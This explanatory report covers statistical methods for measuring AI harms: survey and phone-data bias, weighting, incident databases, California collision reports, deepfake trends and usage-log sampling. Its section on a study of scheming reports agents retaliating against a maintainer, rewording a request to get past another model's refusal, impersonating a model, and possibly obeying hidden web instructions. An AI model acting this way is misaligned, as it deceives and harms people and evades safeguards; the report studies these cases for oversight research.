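Researchers had a rare chance to measure this error during the 2021 US vaccination campaign, because the CDC was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had had a first dose: Delphi-Facebook, run by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook; Household Pulse, run by the US Census Bureau; and a survey run by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos.

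| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per wave | 1,000 per wave |
| Recruitment | Facebook news feed | Text message and email | Post, to a standing panel |
| Share of invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Random sample with the same typical error | about 9 | about 13 | about 140 |

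The last row is calculated from the errors, with σ set at 0.5. It agrees with the results of Bradley and colleagues, who estimated an effective sample size below 10 for Delphi-Facebook in April and a loss of over 99% for Household Pulse by May. The 140 for Axios-Ipsos is rough because it comes from a single wave, in which chance matters more. The 95% confidence interval for Axios-Ipsos contained the CDC figure in 10 of the 11 waves studied, whereas the interval for Household Pulse almost never did.

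The CDC count also had errors, because some states reported late. Bradley and colleagues tested how their results would change if the count were off by 5% or 10%. If true uptake was around 60%, a 10% error would be about 6 percentage points, too small to explain a gap of 14 or 17 points.

A small survey can also be badly wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them missed the CDC figure too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by an average of 37 points. A designed survey about a tenth of that size overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. Axios-Ipsos did well because it recruited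 by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to panel members who had no internet at home.

All of this evidence comes from surveys, which people can choose not to answer. The lesson also applies to passive data because Meng's identity depends only on who ends up in the data, so a person whose phone sends no location counts the same as a person who ignores a questionnaire. If anything, passive data are usually weaker. Facebook at least invited a random sample of its active users and knew how many responded.

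### Phones at the polling station

Phone location data are fully passive. SafeGraph, a US company, collected them through apps such as maps and weather services from about 47 million devices whose users had agreed to location tracking. During the pandemic, the CDC used the data to study social distancing, and several cities used them to shape policy. But *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020* points out that outsiders do not know how a device enters the panel. Devices also drop in and out as people install apps or change their settings.

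To test the data, researchers needed an independent record of who had visited a place. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used polling places, because North Carolina's records for the 2018 election show who voted in person on election day, with their age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places. For each place, they took SafeGraph's device count on election day and subtracted the average for the days before and after to remove ordinary visitors. They then divided the result by the number of voters.

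This ratio was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) or non-white (−0.11). To check whether something about the buildings had produced the pattern, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays. Election day stood out clearly.

The correlations are weak, but they could greatly affect decisions based on the data. If a health department distributed masks according to SafeGraph's visitor counts, the polling places with the oldest and least white voters would get 13% of the masks, although they had 21% of the voters. The youngest and whitest places would get 33% instead of 25%. Because these results compare places rather than individuals, they do not prove that an older voter was less likely to be in the data than a younger one at the same polling place.

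SafeGraph had already published a check suggesting that its data represented demographic groups well. For this check, SafeGraph assumed that the people whose devices it tracked in each neighbourhood were a typical mix of the residents. If 30% of a neighbourhood's residents were over 65, it counted 30% of the phones there as belonging to people over 65, even if hardly any of them did. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, made the same assumption in a study of the whole country and found that most age groups were within 5% of their proper share. This method cannot detect bias inside neighbourhoods, so the bias there could be larger.

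### Weighting to known totals

The standard repair is to count people from underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey shows how this works, because it did not adjust for education. These are Bradley and colleagues' figures for late March 2021:

| Education | Share of US adults | Share of Facebook sample | Vaccinated, within the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 21% | 40% |
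| Some college | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| Four-year degree | 19% | 25% | 62% |
| Postgraduate | 11% | 18% | 73% |

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A respondent in the top row would count as 39/21, or about 1.9 people, and one in the bottom row as about 0.6. Averaging the last column gives an uptake of 56% with the sample's shares and 52% with the population's. Weighting therefore lowers the estimate by only about 4 points, when the survey was more than 10 points too high.

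Weighting assumes that within each group, the people in the data resemble the people who are missing. If graduates who answer the survey are more likely to be vaccinated than graduates who ignore it, giving graduates their correct share does not remove that bias. This probably happened with Household Pulse, which weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than 10 percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence contributed, since both are linked to vaccination and to who answers surveys. Neither of the large surveys asked about party preference, and there is no agreed national total to weight it to.

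Bradley and colleagues also reweighted a March wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. This raised its estimate from 36% to 37%, compared with 35% from the CDC and 46% from Facebook. The weaker weighting explained very little of the gap, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as recruitment.

Researchers weight phone data in the same way. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) weights each census tract (a small area used for official statistics) by its true population divided by the number of its residents in the data. If a tract has 4,000 residents and 200 of them appear, each recorded visit counts as 20. This corrects for tracts with few phones but not for which residents of a tract carry one, and SafeGraph's own check fell short on the same point.

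Weighting by more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible, but it soon leaves only a handful of people in some groups. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) proposes using multilevel regression and poststratification on data from a single phone company. A statistical model estimates the figure for each small group, partly from similar groups, and the researcher then weights the estimates by each group's share of the population. Researchers may need to work out new corrections for each dataset. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026), which compared two sources of phone data with Mexico's 2020 census, describes representativeness as dependent on both the source and the location.

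Large weights make an estimate less precise because it comes to depend heavily on a few people. Bradley and colleagues' figures imply that the weights in Household Pulse reduced the precision of 75,000 responses to that of about 16,000, before accounting for any bias. If a group is missing altogether, weighting cannot help, even when the group's size is known, because there are no responses from it to weight.

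### A small random sample as an anchor

The other repair is to collect a small random sample of the population and use it to correct the large dataset. Suppose the researcher with 250,000 records also questions 1,000 randomly chosen adults, all of whom answer, and finds that 50% are vaccinated, give or take 3 points. The 8-point difference between this figure and the 58% from the records is an estimate of the records' bias.

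Pooling the two sources would waste the sample. The average of all 251,000 answers is 57.97%, because the records outnumber the sample by 250 to 1. If the researcher weights the two sources by their effective sizes, 39 and 1,000, the estimate is 50.3%. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than they would get by size alone. The researcher also needs the random sample to estimate the effective size of the records.

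The records are still useful for comparing smaller groups, such as US states. A sample of 1,000 people includes about 20 per state, too few for a comparison, whereas 250,000 records include about 5,000 per state. The researcher can subtract 8 points from every state's figure if the bias is about the same everywhere. If it varies between states, that correction will be right for the national figure but wrong for many of the states.

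An anchor has to be close to a random sample, and refusals to take part can make it less random. It also works best for fairly common things, since a small sample will contain few or no cases of a rare harm.

### When a biased record still shows a trend

A monitor does not always need to measure the level of something accurately to detect changes in it. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They said they had built the survey to detect changes quickly and locally, such as a jump in COVID-19 symptoms in one city, and that it could do this despite a bias if the bias stayed constant or changed slowly. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone nearby who was ill closely followed official case numbers.

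Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the survey's error can grow even if nobody's habits change. Bradley and colleagues had pointed out that the error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, which looks like a changing bias. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's model, half of adults are keen on vaccines and half are sceptical. Sceptics are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so they make up 20% of respondents. The first two rows below follow this model. The third shows what would happen if the sceptics then began to catch up.

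| Keen adults vaccinated | Sceptics vaccinated | True uptake | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 76% |

Between the first row and the second, the survey's error grows from 3 points to 12, but its estimate stays at 1.2 times the truth. The relative change is therefore correct, because uptake quadruples both in the survey and in reality, but the rise in percentage points is overstated, at 54 instead of 45. Bradley and colleagues found this kind of error in the real data, where both large surveys overestimated how fast uptake was rising.

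Between the second row and the third, true uptake rises by 10 points but the survey estimate rises by only 4. Each person is as likely to answer as before, but all the new vaccinations are among people who rarely answer. Relative changes are right only if the ratio between the estimate and the truth stays constant. That normally requires stable recording habits and a change that is proportionally the same among people who tend to appear in the data and people who tend not to.

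In the real survey, the relationship with the CDC figures was nearly linear in each state for the first few months, as the model predicts, but began to curve in April and May. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that hesitant people may have become more willing both to get vaccinated and to answer the survey, or that the CDC figures had started to include children, whom the survey left out.

They also object to describing the survey as equivalent to a handful of people, because that figure applies only to estimating national uptake. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by uptake in late March as well as the survey did. The survey's ranking was still poor then, because the states' true rates were close together. By May, when the rates had spread out, Bradley and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 with the CDC's ranking, up from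 0.31 in March. The survey was therefore much more useful for comparing states than its effective size suggests, but only once the differences were large.

The SafeGraph data show how a passive source can fail the stability condition. Li and colleagues compared the number of devices with the US population for each month from 2018 to 2022. Coverage fell from 13.4% in May 2022 to 4.9% in July, possibly because of a disruption at a data provider. A researcher using the device count to measure activity would have recorded a 63% drop in two months. Dividing by the total number of devices would remove that drop, but it would not correct for changes in which areas the panel covered. Li and colleagues found that rural areas were underrepresented until late 2019 and overrepresented afterwards, so a comparison of urban and rural areas across that date would mix real changes in movement with changes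 in the panel.

### Who is missing from AI data

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computer without the developer receiving any logs. People who want to misuse AI have a reason to choose such a model, so misuse, which the monitor is meant to detect, is probably less likely to be recorded than other use.

Leaving people out of the data could distort trends as well as levels. Suppose 3,000 people use AI to write scam messages, 2,000 through a company's online service and 1,000 with local models, which run on their own machines. The company bans half of the scammers on its service, and they all switch to local models. Its logs now show half as many scammers as before, although the total is still 3,000. A random survey could estimate how many people run local models, but few scammers would admit using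 them for scams.

Some business customers have agreements under which the AI developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. These customers are unlikely to be typical, since organisations that handle medical, legal or financial secrets have the most reason to ask for such terms. If a model makes more serious mistakes in that kind of work, the developer's logs will understate them. The developer could weight its remaining traffic to match the missing customers' industries, but it would have to assume that a hospital that allows storage uses AI the same way as one that forbids it.

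Other harms leave plenty of evidence but no sign that AI was involved. A bank's customer may never learn that a model rejected her loan application. A doctor may copy a wrong dose from a chatbot and record it on the chart as his own decision. Incident databases built from news reports cannot contain such cases, so weighting the cases they do contain cannot correct for the missing ones.

An investigator could look for events missing from the data by starting from the harm. For example, a health regulator could draw 500 medication errors at random and ask the staff involved whether an AI system had suggested the dose. If AI had played a part in 2% of medication errors, the sample would contain about 10 such cases, enough for a rough estimate. This method would still miss errors that nobody noticed and cases in which staff did not want to say that AI was involved.

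## Counting AI incidents from news and public posts

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents both draw mainly on news stories, but they count incidents in quite different ways.

### From articles to entries

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of them send in articles they come across about incidents, though some also run keyword searches. Human editors check the submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. If a few of those people lost interest, the count could fall without any change in the number of harms.

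The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to classify news coverage. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and everything else. The software processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so if a family sues over a death six months after the first reports, the monitor may count the lawsuit as a second incident. It also picks up articles about general patterns, such as the dangers of companion chatbots.

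Duplicates and general stories can make up most of a count. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching US entries for 2025 and eight for 2024 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the stories | Volunteers | A news-intelligence platform |
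| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models |
| Total when Mengesha and colleagues counted | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Recent counts | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 | Up to 435 a month in early 2026 |

The AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The article links the increase to the wider use of AI. That is plausible, but more harm per use or more press interest would also have raised the count.

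*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent combined count. It merged the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, dropped OECD entries that involved no actual harm, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor's share was even larger in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving children. After deduplication, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The apparent size of the problem therefore depends on which database a researcher uses.

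Dates are uncertain too. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 of their incidents more closely and found no record of when the harm began for 865 of them, so they had to use the date the database gave. A monthly chart of such data partly shows when people wrote about harms, not only when the harms began.

### Which harms get through

Some harms pass more easily than others through the six filters between a harm and a database, which range from detection to the database's own definition of an incident. A shocking answer from a chatbot in the United States passes easily because the user sees it and knows that it came from an AI system, a screenshot preserves it, the post spreads, and reporters write about it in English. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car also passes more easily, because a regulator investigates it.

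Mengesha and colleagues contrast these cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each refusal looks ordinary, so the pattern is hard to detect and even harder to attribute to AI. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist covers it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and the harm ends without anyone having identified it.

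Differences at each filter compound. If a shocking answer has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and an unfair refusal has a 40% chance, about 53% of the shocking answers reach the database, compared with about 0.4% of the unfair refusals. If the two harms were equally common, the database would list about 130 shocking answers for every unfair refusal.

Some harms fall between these extremes because they leave a record but often don't reach the press. Bias cases may surface only through a lawsuit or an academic survey, and governments may suppress details of incidents related to terrorism. The companies that supplied or used the AI system reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

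Incident databases usually lack the evidence needed to explain the incidents they list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they rely on public information, which seldom includes an agent's reasoning text, browser history or record of actions. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. The agent may have obeyed malicious instructions hidden on a web page, or it may have misread what its user wanted. A news story would describe the leak the same way in both cases, although they need different fixes.

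### A test against collision reports

Most kinds of harm have no fuller list that could show what the databases miss. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, and penalises those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the collision reports as a reference series for the AI Incident Database.

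They found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 news reports attached. In the months both sources cover, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state's records had between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

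The team shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result. The best correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind. They tested the shifts because the mean delay between an incident and a report about it was 170 days, which might have hidden a closer match. However, the paper's appendix describes the database series as dated by incident. If so, late articles could not have shifted it.

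Abraham and colleagues also borrowed an idea from public health, where officials who cannot measure a disease exactly may still say which phase an outbreak has reached. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" and "rare occurrence", through "rapid expansion" and "endemic and unmitigated", to "endemic and mitigated" and "rare and mitigated". Fixed rules assign each month to a phase according to how its count compares with the average and whether recent counts are rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

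**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Cruise's history shows how the two sources can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in California and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the database, however, the average was higher for the following six months than for the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge of press coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the database did not show that most of the danger from Cruise's cars had gone.

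### How much the test proves

Counts of 0 to 4 a month limit how strong a correlation any such comparison could find. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covers a random 8% of them. The database would then be an unbiased sample, but its correlation with the collisions would still be only about 0.42. The measured correlation is 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.33, which excludes 0.42. On these assumptions, small counts explain much of the weak correlation but not all of it.

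Months without incidents also strongly affected the comparison of phases. The rules put every such month into "no evidenced occurrence", including 46 of the 85 months that the paper compares. California's series was never in that phase, because the state received at least one report every month, so the sources could not have agreed in those 46 months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is a weak match but better than the kappa suggests.

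The two series also record different kinds of event. California counts collisions by test vehicles in one state, including minor ones that no newspaper would cover. The database covers any alleged harm, anywhere. Its autonomous-vehicle entries include accusations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and an incident involving the Waze navigation app and a wildfire. A comparison limited to California collisions that injured someone would have been fairer to the database.

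The paper also says that its comparison covers 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Eighty-five months would fit if the window began in February 2018 or ended in January 2026. If it ended in January 2026, the last 11 months would fall after the database sample stopped, and some of the empty months would be empty only because the sample didn't cover them. The paper also gives the state's monthly minimum as zero in one place but says in another that every month had at least one collision.

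These weaknesses make the exact figures unreliable, but the database was still a poor way to track collisions. Anyone using it to find out whether Californian test cars were crashing more often would have learned almost nothing.

Companies reported driving 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database listed 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell while the raw count stayed flat, and Abraham and colleagues infer that the incidents are due to growth in driving rather than growing danger. However, a decline of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

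### Judgement by experts

Abraham and colleagues accept that a formula applied to the database cannot recover the phases, but they argue that people who know the industry can. To demonstrate this, they set aside the Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising, and noted that the few incidents outside California came from small trials. They then read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. Three events stood out: the first Waymo incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that showed a second large fleet was on the road, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

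This is a sensible way to read news reports, and the raw count leaves all of this out. But the researchers read the reports themselves, already knowing how events had turned out and with the collision data in front of them. Their dates also match the state's record only loosely. The nearest lasting changes in the collision series came in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the researchers' dates. A real test would have specialists who had not seen the state's figures judge the reports, then compare their judgements with those figures.

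The method also assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mainly follow the number of miles driven. That may be true of Waymo and Cruise, but a safety monitor needs to test that assumption. Abraham and colleagues concede that their experts identified changes in deployment rather than risk.

### The deepfake case

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) have no equivalent of California's reports. Anonymous people make them with free software, and nobody counts how often. Abraham and colleagues looked for a lasting change across 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from March 2017 to September 2025.

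In place of miles driven, they used the popularity of eight software projects for making deepfakes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars that users had given each project and halved the weight of old stars every 24 months. Searches for "deepfake" on Google stood in for public attention. A regression then predicted each month's incidents from the GitHub index, the searches and a smooth curve over time. What remained was the excess:

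**excess = log(incidents recorded) − log(incidents predicted)**

The excess jumped in March 2022 and on average stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. Incidents averaged 6.5 a month in that period, up from 0.2 or 0.3. The paper concludes that deepfakes went straight from dormant to "endemic and unmitigated". The jump still appeared when the team changed the half-life of the stars and several statistical settings.

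Those checks show that the result does not depend on one setting, but they all use the same news reports and the same substitute for exposure. Starring a GitHub project is closer to bookmarking it than to using it. Stars also don't count people who make deepfakes with commercial apps, so if those apps replaced the GitHub projects, the index could fall while use rose. Because the prediction already includes a curve over time, the excess measures departures from that curve, not the level of danger.

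The label "unmitigated" is less well supported than the jump. Under the paper's own six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk, which is a judgement about policy rather than a result from the data. When they divided the years more finely, the last eight months had the highest rate of any period, 13.2 incidents a month, but the excess was close to the historical average because the GitHub index had risen so much. They leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the index had just grown faster than the incidents.

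A phase label can spread quickly. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a study had found it happening on an industrial scale. The database had drawn on news reports, which were now being presented as a scientific finding. Abraham and colleagues themselves cite this episode as a reason to have experts make such declarations with care.

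### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues' framework does not rely on the databases for its main estimate. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: how many of the people or conversations in which a given harm could occur involve that harm in each period? In their chatbot case, the question is how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm included a bad reply from the chatbot.

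The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure independently, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statements
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree

The fourth option distinguishes the method from an ordinary count, which always yields a number. If the analyst can estimate both trends, the case is classified as escalating, mitigating, concentrating (fewer people are exposed, but their outcomes are worse) or receding. Otherwise, it is unclassifiable.

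In the chatbot case, the databases supply only a lower limit on the harm, and even that was hard to estimate. A language model read the AI Incident Database and estimated how many harmful conversations each matching entry described. It estimated a total of two conversations for the two entries from 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve entries from 2025. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose at least 5,000-fold. Two entries accounted for almost all of that increase. One concerned chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide, and the other was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

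The OpenAI statement arguably should not have counted, because it describes what users said and the question was how chatbots replied. Counting it did little damage here because the main estimate for 2025, about 4 million conversations, was far above the lower limit. If Mengesha and colleagues had relied on the database, a single company announcement would have looked like a widespread surge in incidents.

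The analysts express their uncertainty about each estimate as a factor, which they choose by judgement. They chose a factor of 2 for harm, meaning that the true figure probably lies between half and twice the estimate, and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws thousands of possible values and counts how often each classification results. This gave 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These percentages depend on the chosen factors, and with a factor of 5 for harm, the same estimates would support no firm conclusion.

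The method is limited for deliberate attacks because exposure is very hard to estimate when criminals do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues declined to name a trend for cyberattacks or for deepfake scams, the harm closest to Abraham and colleagues' second case. Abraham and colleagues announced an endemic phase from much the same public evidence on deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a very broad group of people who might be targeted, which they call a weak denominator.

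### Searching public posts

News databases are particularly bad at recording what AI agents do, since an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files rarely makes the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared screenshots of an AI system's behaviour or links to a conversation with it. They were looking for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer, and for related behaviour that was covert or at odds with the user's wishes.

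Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chat, and contain a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 received at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the team had 698 incidents.

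Most of the 698 incidents were minor or uncertain. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning that scheming or something like it was a better explanation than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

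Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of two people on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the two people's scores matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests the model applies the rules competently, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to just 0.2% of the posts that deserved less, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

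The most widely quotable result is the growth. These are the figures for the first and last 32 days:

| | First period | Last period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

The lower two rows show that people were posting more about AI, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in the first row. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because incidents averaged two a day at the start and ten at the end.

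However, growth in the use of agents could explain the rise, and the check does little to rule this out. People who only chat with an AI system can still complain about it on X, but a system can delete files only if it is an agent with access to them. Several popular agents and coding models came out during the five months, including OpenClaw, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. If the number of agent sessions tripled and users became 63% more likely to post about a bad one, incidents would rise 4.9-fold even if agents behaved exactly as before. Agents also tend to log their actions, so as their use grew, a larger share of complaints would include evidence good enough for a score of 5.

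Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider adoption, changed reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes, and say they cannot distinguish between these with their method. To do so, they would need the number of agent sessions, which only the developers have.

The study is stronger evidence that certain behaviours occur outside the laboratory. In one case, a coding agent sent another company's model a request to transcribe a YouTube video, and the model refused. The agent rewrote the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and the model complied. In another, an agent that had failed to start Claude Opus pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A few confirmed cases like these are enough to show that an agent can deceive people or other models in ordinary use. Deletions and outages are harder to interpret, because an agent that misunderstood its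 instructions could cause them too.

Posts on X are also an incomplete sample. The people who post are often programmers or AI enthusiasts, while employees who see an agent misbehave at work may not be free to share the log. The largest gap is in scheming, because users can post only about deception they notice. Successfully hidden actions never enter the data. If models became better at concealment, the count could fall even as the problem grew.

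### What mandatory reports would add

California's collision reports were useful because companies had to file them under a fixed definition and report their mileage. General AI laws now also require some incident reports, but none offers the same combination.

The EU's AI Act has two separate channels for reporting serious incidents. Companies that provide or deploy systems the Act defines as "high-risk" must report to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", report to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

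The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others. The high-risk channel is therefore unlikely to produce enough years of data to show a trend before the end of the decade.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require the reports to be made public.

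Events on that scale should be very rare, so the reports could not serve as a reference for everyday harms such as bad medical advice. Even for catastrophes, they would provide little data. If a year passed without a report, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, because at that rate about 5% of years would have no events. The reports would also miss any event that the company had not noticed.

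These reports would provide data on exposure only if developers also had to say how many conversations or agent sessions they had handled, but they could provide evidence about causes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of an agent's actions, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then tell whether an incident was caused by a hidden malicious instruction or a misunderstanding.

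US securities law already produces a public record of AI risks, but the record has gaps because the law is meant to inform investors. Listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each incident. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Investors can lose money when a system fails, while the other harms mostly affect people outside the company.

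Even an incomplete official list could be used to estimate how many incidents the news misses. Suppose an authority receives reports of 100 serious incidents in a year, the news databases list 60 that meet the same definition, and 20 appear on both lists. The press found 20% of the incidents reported to the authority. If it is just as likely to find incidents that companies did not report, its 60 cases are also about 20% of the total, so there were about 300 incidents. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

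The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, and they probably would not be. A company has more reason to report an incident that is already in the newspapers, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The authorities would also have to do the matching themselves, because outsiders would not have the reports.

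## Estimating AI misbehaviour from developers' usage logs

Most bad answers from a chatbot never appear in a newspaper or on X, but the developer's logs contain them, along with all the conversations that went well. The developer can therefore estimate a behaviour's *prevalence*, the share of responses that show it.

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, the developer draws a sample of its *production traffic*, the real requests and responses of a model in use. A grader, either a person or another AI model, labels each sampled response. The developer then corrects the totals for how it chose the sample and for the grader's mistakes, and reports a rate, such as 35 per 100,000 responses.

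### Weighting by the chance of selection

A plain random sample wastes most of the grader's time when the behaviour is rare. Checking mainly the items that a detector has flagged finds many more bad ones, but it makes the behaviour look much more common than it is. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each checked item as one divided by its chance of being checked.

Suppose a company has 1 million items, and its detector has flagged 10,000 of them.

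| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Checked | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance of being checked | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Bad items found | 300 | 5 |
| Each one counts as | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated bad items | 3,000 | 500 |

The estimate is 3,500 bad items, or 0.35%. A count based on the flags alone would miss 500 of them. The unweighted share of bad items among those checked is 305 out of 10,900, or 2.8%, eight times the estimate.

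The estimate of 3,500 has a margin of error of about 500. If the company had spread the same 10,900 checks evenly over all the items, it would have found about 38 bad ones, and the margin would have been about 1,100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five bad items that the detector missed, because each counts as 100 in the estimate.

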